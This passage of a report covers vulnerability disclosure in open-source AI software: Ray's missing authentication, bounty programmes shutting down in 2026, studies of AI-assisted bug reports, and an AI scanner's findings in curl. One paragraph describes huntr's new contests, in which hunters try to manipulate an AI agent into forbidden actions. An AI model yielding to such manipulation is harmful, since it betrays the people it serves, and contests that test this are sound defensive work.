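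A dispute can also keep a flaw out of CISA's KEV catalog, which lists only flaws that organisations can take clear action on. In October 2025, Leitschuh explained that Ray's missing login was not in the catalog because Anyscale had not issued a patch, although VulnCheck had included it in its own list of exploited flaws since August 2024. Although there was little public evidence of successful attacks on the browser flaw, which Anyscale had accepted and fixed, agencies received an urgent order about it. They had gone for years without such an order about the missing login, the flaw behind ShadowRay.

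### Defaults that have become safer

Anyscale changed its position gradually. Even in 2023 it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication eventually. After Oligo reported the attacks in March 2024, Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool for finding open ports. A clean result doesn't guarantee that a cluster is closed, since a firewall may forward traffic in ways the tool doesn't test.

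In November 2025, Saglam, writing for Anyscale, called authentication "A Missing Layer in Ray's Security Story". Nine months later, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) wrote that token authentication was still opt-in but that Anyscale was working to make it the default. That change began with Ray 2.59.

PyTorch made a similar change when it turned on weights-only loading by default, and Langflow did the same when it turned off automatic login. Such changes tend to break some existing installations, so developers usually leave a way to restore the old behaviour. From Ray 2.61, an owner who wants a cluster without a login has to disable authentication on every machine and client. Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

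## What happens to a report, and who pays for the work?

A researcher who has proved that a flaw is real still needs somebody to fix it, and in an open-source project that person may be a volunteer with little spare time. Bounty programmes used to pay for many of these reports, but several of the best-known ones stopped in 2026, just as AI models were making flaws much cheaper to find.

### From a private report to an alert

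Suppose a researcher has found a path traversal flaw in an experiment tracker. Many projects explain how to report it in a file called SECURITY.md, and some on GitHub offer a private form that only the maintainers can read. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, worked out the usual route from there by studying 3,798 GitHub advisories and 4,033 bounty reports. It goes roughly like this:

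| Stage | Who does the work | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: checking that the report is real, new and serious | Maintainers, or a bounty platform's staff | A missing proof, or an argument about severity |
| Patch | Maintainers, sometimes starting from the finder's suggestion | Few people know that part of the code |
| CVE | An approved organisation such as GitHub | Nobody asks for a number, or the record stays unpublished |
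| Publication | Maintainers release the new version and an advisory | The fix isn't ready by the agreed date |
| Alert | GitHub reviews the advisory and notifies projects that use the package | The advisory waits for review |

The time it takes to resolve a report varies widely. About half of the bounty reports that led to a CVE were closed within two weeks. NVIDIA took 81 days to release fixes for the Triton attack that Wiz reported. The SGLang flaws that Orca Security reported became public before there was a fix. A researcher should probably plan for three months and agree on a disclosure date at the start.

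At the final stage, an advisory can wait unreviewed in GitHub's database, where it doesn't trigger alerts. In September 2023 the database held 14,588 reviewed advisories and 197,609 unreviewed ones. Many of the unreviewed ones probably concern software that nobody installs as an open-source package, so the backlog is less alarming than it looks. But attackers can already read the advisories in it, and they needed only hours to act on an MLflow vulnerability after its CVE record appeared.

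### Half of the AI flaws had no fix

*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) uses 6,427 reports from huntr to compare AI and machine-learning projects with other software. The AI reports took 85.7 days on average to review. Among AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% were still unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% of rated flaws in other software. (A poster of the same work gives 0.03%, but the text's fix rate of 99.7% implies 0.3%.) Of the CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws, 44.4% were missing from the NVD.

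In the talk *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, Ayala describes AI flaws as harder to fix. That may be true, but this comparison of AI reports with others is weak evidence for it, because the results are preliminary and the two groups come from different periods. The AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025, after huntr had changed owners, and the others date from the two years before.

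The rules for publishing reports may explain much of the gap. In the larger study, Ayala and colleagues mention that reported flaws were not public until maintainers had provided a fix. If this applied to most of the earlier huntr reports, the fix rate was almost certain to be close to 100%, because unfixed flaws would never have entered the sample.

The review times also look odd, with only 2.2% of the AI reports finished within two weeks and 81.5% taking between one and three months. The average of 85.7 days is just under 90 days, a common deadline for disclosure, which suggests that many reports ran until the deadline. If so, the average would be a poor measure of how long a maintainer needs to understand a flaw in AI software.

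Even without a comparison group, it matters that 49.5% of these flaws were public with no fix recorded. Of the AI flaws, 72% were rated high or critical. Hunters have a reason to argue for high ratings, since severe flaws usually earn them more, but even a moderate flaw is a nuisance for an owner who has no update to install.

Ayala and Garcia blame the missing NVD entries partly on a processing backlog that began in 2024 at NIST, which runs the database. The earlier study found 47 CVEs missing from it, mostly because of delays in publishing CVE records. When the researchers told MITRE, 12 of the missing CVEs appeared immediately. Maintainers can reduce the damage by also publishing a GitHub advisory, because GitHub's alerts don't require a CVE.

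### Huntr, from 2020 to 2026

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 to pay for reports of flaws in open-source software of all kinds. Protect AI bought it in 2023, when huntr had a network of more than ten thousand researchers and had recently been the fifth-largest assigner of CVE numbers. Protect AI limited huntr to AI and machine learning and opened with a contest on Hugging Face's Transformers library, with a reward of $50,000. Huntr paid the person who found a flaw, and would also pay the maintainers to fix it if the finder hadn't supplied a patch. Bounties for AI software were higher than they had been for general software.

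This greatly affected what the public knows about AI tools. Two-thirds of the flaws in Wang and colleagues' collection came from huntr.

Maintainers had mixed feelings about bounty programmes. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve*, first asked 51 maintainers who had used huntr to list what was good and bad about handling bounty reports. They then asked 90 maintainers, including some who used other programmes, to rate the answers, and interviewed 17 people. The maintainers most valued private disclosure and the attention that a programme brought to their project. They had the most difficulty with hunters who cared mainly about money or CVEs and with the pressure to review reports, followed by reports with no working proof. Many maintainers have no background in security, and those surveyed wanted to be able to ask a security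 expert for help.

Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr in July 2025. A year later it ended the programme for open-source flaws, according to an FAQ from Huntr:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The first of huntr's new contests opened |
| June 30 | Huntr stopped accepting reports of open-source flaws |
| July 31 | It locked every remaining report and stopped paying bounties for them |
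| August 30 | Guaranteed access to old reports ended |

Huntr advised maintainers to move to another reporting channel, such as GitHub's security advisories, and to save any old reports they wanted to keep. Its separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

Huntr said it made the change mainly to relieve maintainers of triage. Its *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* also lists hunters' complaints about months of waiting, duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores. In the new contests, a hunter tries to talk an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, into doing something forbidden. A computer checks whether the attempt worked, and the best players win cash.

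The change probably makes life easier for everyone involved, but the contests test whether a model resists manipulation, so they won't reveal a missing path check in an experiment tracker. The change may also have had a commercial reason, since Huntr says its work helps strengthen Palo Alto Networks' AI security product.

Closing the queue could also have left real flaws in the code, unless the finders reported them to the maintainers some other way. Huntr promised to keep unprocessed reports private, which protects projects from careless publication but doesn't fix the flaws.

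### Four programmes that stopped

Huntr was one of several bug bounty programmes that ended or paused, at least partly. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, ended its bounty in January. curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, built into billions of phones, cars and other devices. The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused in March, and Google paused part of its open-source programme in October.

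| Programme | What stopped | From | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | All payments | End of January 2026 | Too many false and low-quality reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | New submissions | March 27, 2026 | Flaws were arriving faster than projects could fix them |
| Huntr | Reports of open-source flaws | June 30, 2026 | The burden of triage |
| Google | Reports of flaws in its open-source products | October 1, 2026 | A rise in automated reports, most of them invalid |

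curl's programme had been a success for most of its life. It began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, which works out at about $1,150 each. But Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Some were obvious "AI slop", text that a language model had made up. Others looked better but were no more accurate. Disproving each one took time, and Stenberg hoped that people would stop sending them if there was no money in it.

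The Internet Bug Bounty paid only for flaws that maintainers had already confirmed and fixed, so invented ones couldn't earn anything. The finder received 80% of each reward and the project received 20%. HackerOne (2026), which runs the programme, announced a pause because AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Paying for more reports makes the queue longer if they arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

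Google's pause covers only flaws in the products themselves, and some that affect Google Cloud can still go to the cloud programme, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google also pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports, and promised an update in early 2027. Before the pause, Google's *OSS VRP* page offered $500 to $7,500 for a product flaw in one of its most important open-source projects. Google still pays bounties through other programmes. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025, and earlier in 2026 it expected to pay more that year, according to SecurityWeek.

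### Are AI-written reports really worse?

*Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. They collected 120,918 bug reports filed in 101 popular open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. A language model labelled each report by whether AI had helped with it and whether the maintainers had accepted the bug as real. A second model repeated the labelling, and three people settled the disagreements.

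AI was involved in 0.7% of the reports from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports hardly changed. Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter and found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed those with and without AI involvement. Among AI-involved reports that got a clear answer, the share confirmed as real rose by about five percentage points per quarter.

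Maintainers treated reports differently depending on how people had used AI. In most cases, someone ran into a problem and used a model to help explain it. Maintainers did slightly more work on these reports than on ordinary ones, partly because they had to ask which details the person had seen and which were the model's guesses. In 396 cases, the AI had found the bug itself, usually by reading code. Fewer than one in five of these reports got any reply within 30 days, and 62% never got a clear verdict. Maintainers seem to have ignored many of them, perhaps because the bug had not affected any users.

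Maintainers also rejected 24% of the AI-generated reproducers, the short programs or steps meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5% of the others. The sample included only 34 AI-generated reproducers, so 24% is just eight rejections.

None of this shows that curl's complaint was wrong. The study covers public bug trackers, where most reports are about ordinary bugs and there is usually no bounty. Somebody who invents flaws for money would go to a private bounty programme. The researchers could also recognise AI involvement only when the discussion showed some sign of it, and people who send careless reports have little reason to admit how they wrote them. But the study does make it hard to believe that AI use alone makes a report bad.

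The best evidence on private security reports again comes from curl, where the quality of reports changed within months. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that false AI reports have been "practically gone" since spring 2026. All of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. They are typically accurate but far too long, and many include a working proof. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 16% by April.

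The end of the bounty may not explain this improvement, since models were also getting better quickly and Liu and colleagues saw a similar improvement in projects on public trackers. Even with no reward on offer, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day around the middle of 2026, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Removing the money may have discouraged some people who were making things up, but it clearly didn't stop people from looking for flaws.

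The change of platform worked less well. When curl ended the bounty, it moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but it moved them back about a month later, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).

### The cost of a correct report

A correct report creates more work for a maintainer than a false one, and the maintainer can't decently refuse that work. For each flaw, Stenberg has to confirm the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write an advisory and keep the finder informed. At the busiest point this took up almost every working day, and Stenberg's wife began to worry about the hours.

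Most projects have fewer people than curl. By November, maintainers had fixed 12.4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Even careful scanning can overload a project with minor problems. At the request of a curl maintainer, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service examined the code, and on November 5, 2026 it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one go. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what curl's maintainers made of them:

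| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, but only five of those were security flaws, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still outstanding when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

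Researchers can do some of this work for the maintainers. Liu and colleagues tried this with 53 bugs that AI had found by fuzzing. For each bug, they supplied the smallest input that caused the failure and the exact commands to run, retested it on the newest version, and had a person check that the program was being used as its documentation allowed. They also disclosed the use of AI and kept someone available for questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs and rejected two, and most of the rest are still undecided. The routine seems worth copying, though it might work less well for a workflow builder, because a permission flaw is harder to prove than a fuzzer's crash.

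More of the money should probably go towards fixing flaws. Bounties paid for scarce work when finding a flaw took a skilled person weeks, but for many projects the scarce resource is now maintainers' time. Huntr paid for patches and the Internet Bug Bounty set aside a 20% share for fixes, but both have stopped accepting open-source reports. Stenberg would like the companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect many to do so.

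There is also a reasonable case for bounties. Without them, some skilled people will spend their time elsewhere or sell the vulnerabilities they find to buyers who don't want them fixed. Experts have examined curl for decades, but many AI workflow builders and gateways have had no such attention, and a bounty could still pay for a careful first review. It would work better if the same budget also paid somebody to handle the reports.

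### Contests

The Pwn2Own hacking contest added an AI category in 2025. A contest avoids most of the triage problem because the judges see whether each attack works. The flaw goes to the developers afterwards.

The first year was difficult, as the results for Triton and Ollama showed. In 2026, more people applied than there were places. Contestants attempted attacks on ten AI targets, with prizes for attacks on LiteLLM, Ollama and Chroma.

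That shows healthy interest, but it makes the contest an unreliable way to earn a living. A researcher can spend months on an attack and then fail to get a place, or find that a late change in the code has removed the flaw, as FuzzingLabs did. A contest also pays only for the most dramatic flaws in the most popular tools.

### What remains for a newcomer

In 2023, a beginner could pick an AI project on huntr, find a path traversal in its web interface and get paid. That route has closed, and the remaining routes mostly favour people with a track record.

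| Route | Who pays | Difficulty for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| A security company's research team | The company, which gets publicity and better products | Needs evidence of earlier work |
| Consulting and audits | The project, or a company that depends on it | Clients want experience |
| Pwn2Own | The contest's organisers | Needs a full attack, and places are limited |
| Huntr's model-file programme | Palo Alto Networks | Open to reports, but covers only file formats |
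| Huntr's contests | Palo Alto Networks | Easy to enter, but teaches prompt attacks more than code review |
| A private report through GitHub | Nobody | Open wherever the project accepts such reports |

Some projects have also made it harder to submit unpaid reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that after a rush of poor reports over the winter holidays, the project began requiring a minimum "signal", a score based on a researcher's past reports. Since February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team through a chat group instead. The requirement is understandable, but newcomers can't build a record if every project requires one first.

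Much of the work in this field now comes from companies that sell security. Oligo Security, Wiz, Orca Security and Cyera all published major findings on AI tools, and they could spend weeks on one program because finding a famous flaw is good advertising. This arrangement is useful, but it directs attention to software that customers have heard of, since a flaw in an obscure data-pipeline tool is unlikely to make headlines. Audits can fill some of that gap, but someone has to commission them, as Hugging Face did when Trail of Bits audited Gradio.

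For most beginners, the sensible plan is to choose one AI tool they can run at home, learn it well, and report a few flaws through GitHub without pay. Each report should be short and include a harmless demonstration of the flaw and a tested patch. The credit in a published advisory is modest, but it shows an employer that the person can find a real flaw and work with the people who fix it. Time may be better spent on the patches than on the reports, since models can already write the reports.

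This plan suits people who can afford to work unpaid for a while. That is a real loss, because Huntr paid strangers anywhere in the world for a single good find, and no remaining programme does that for AI tools on a similar scale.
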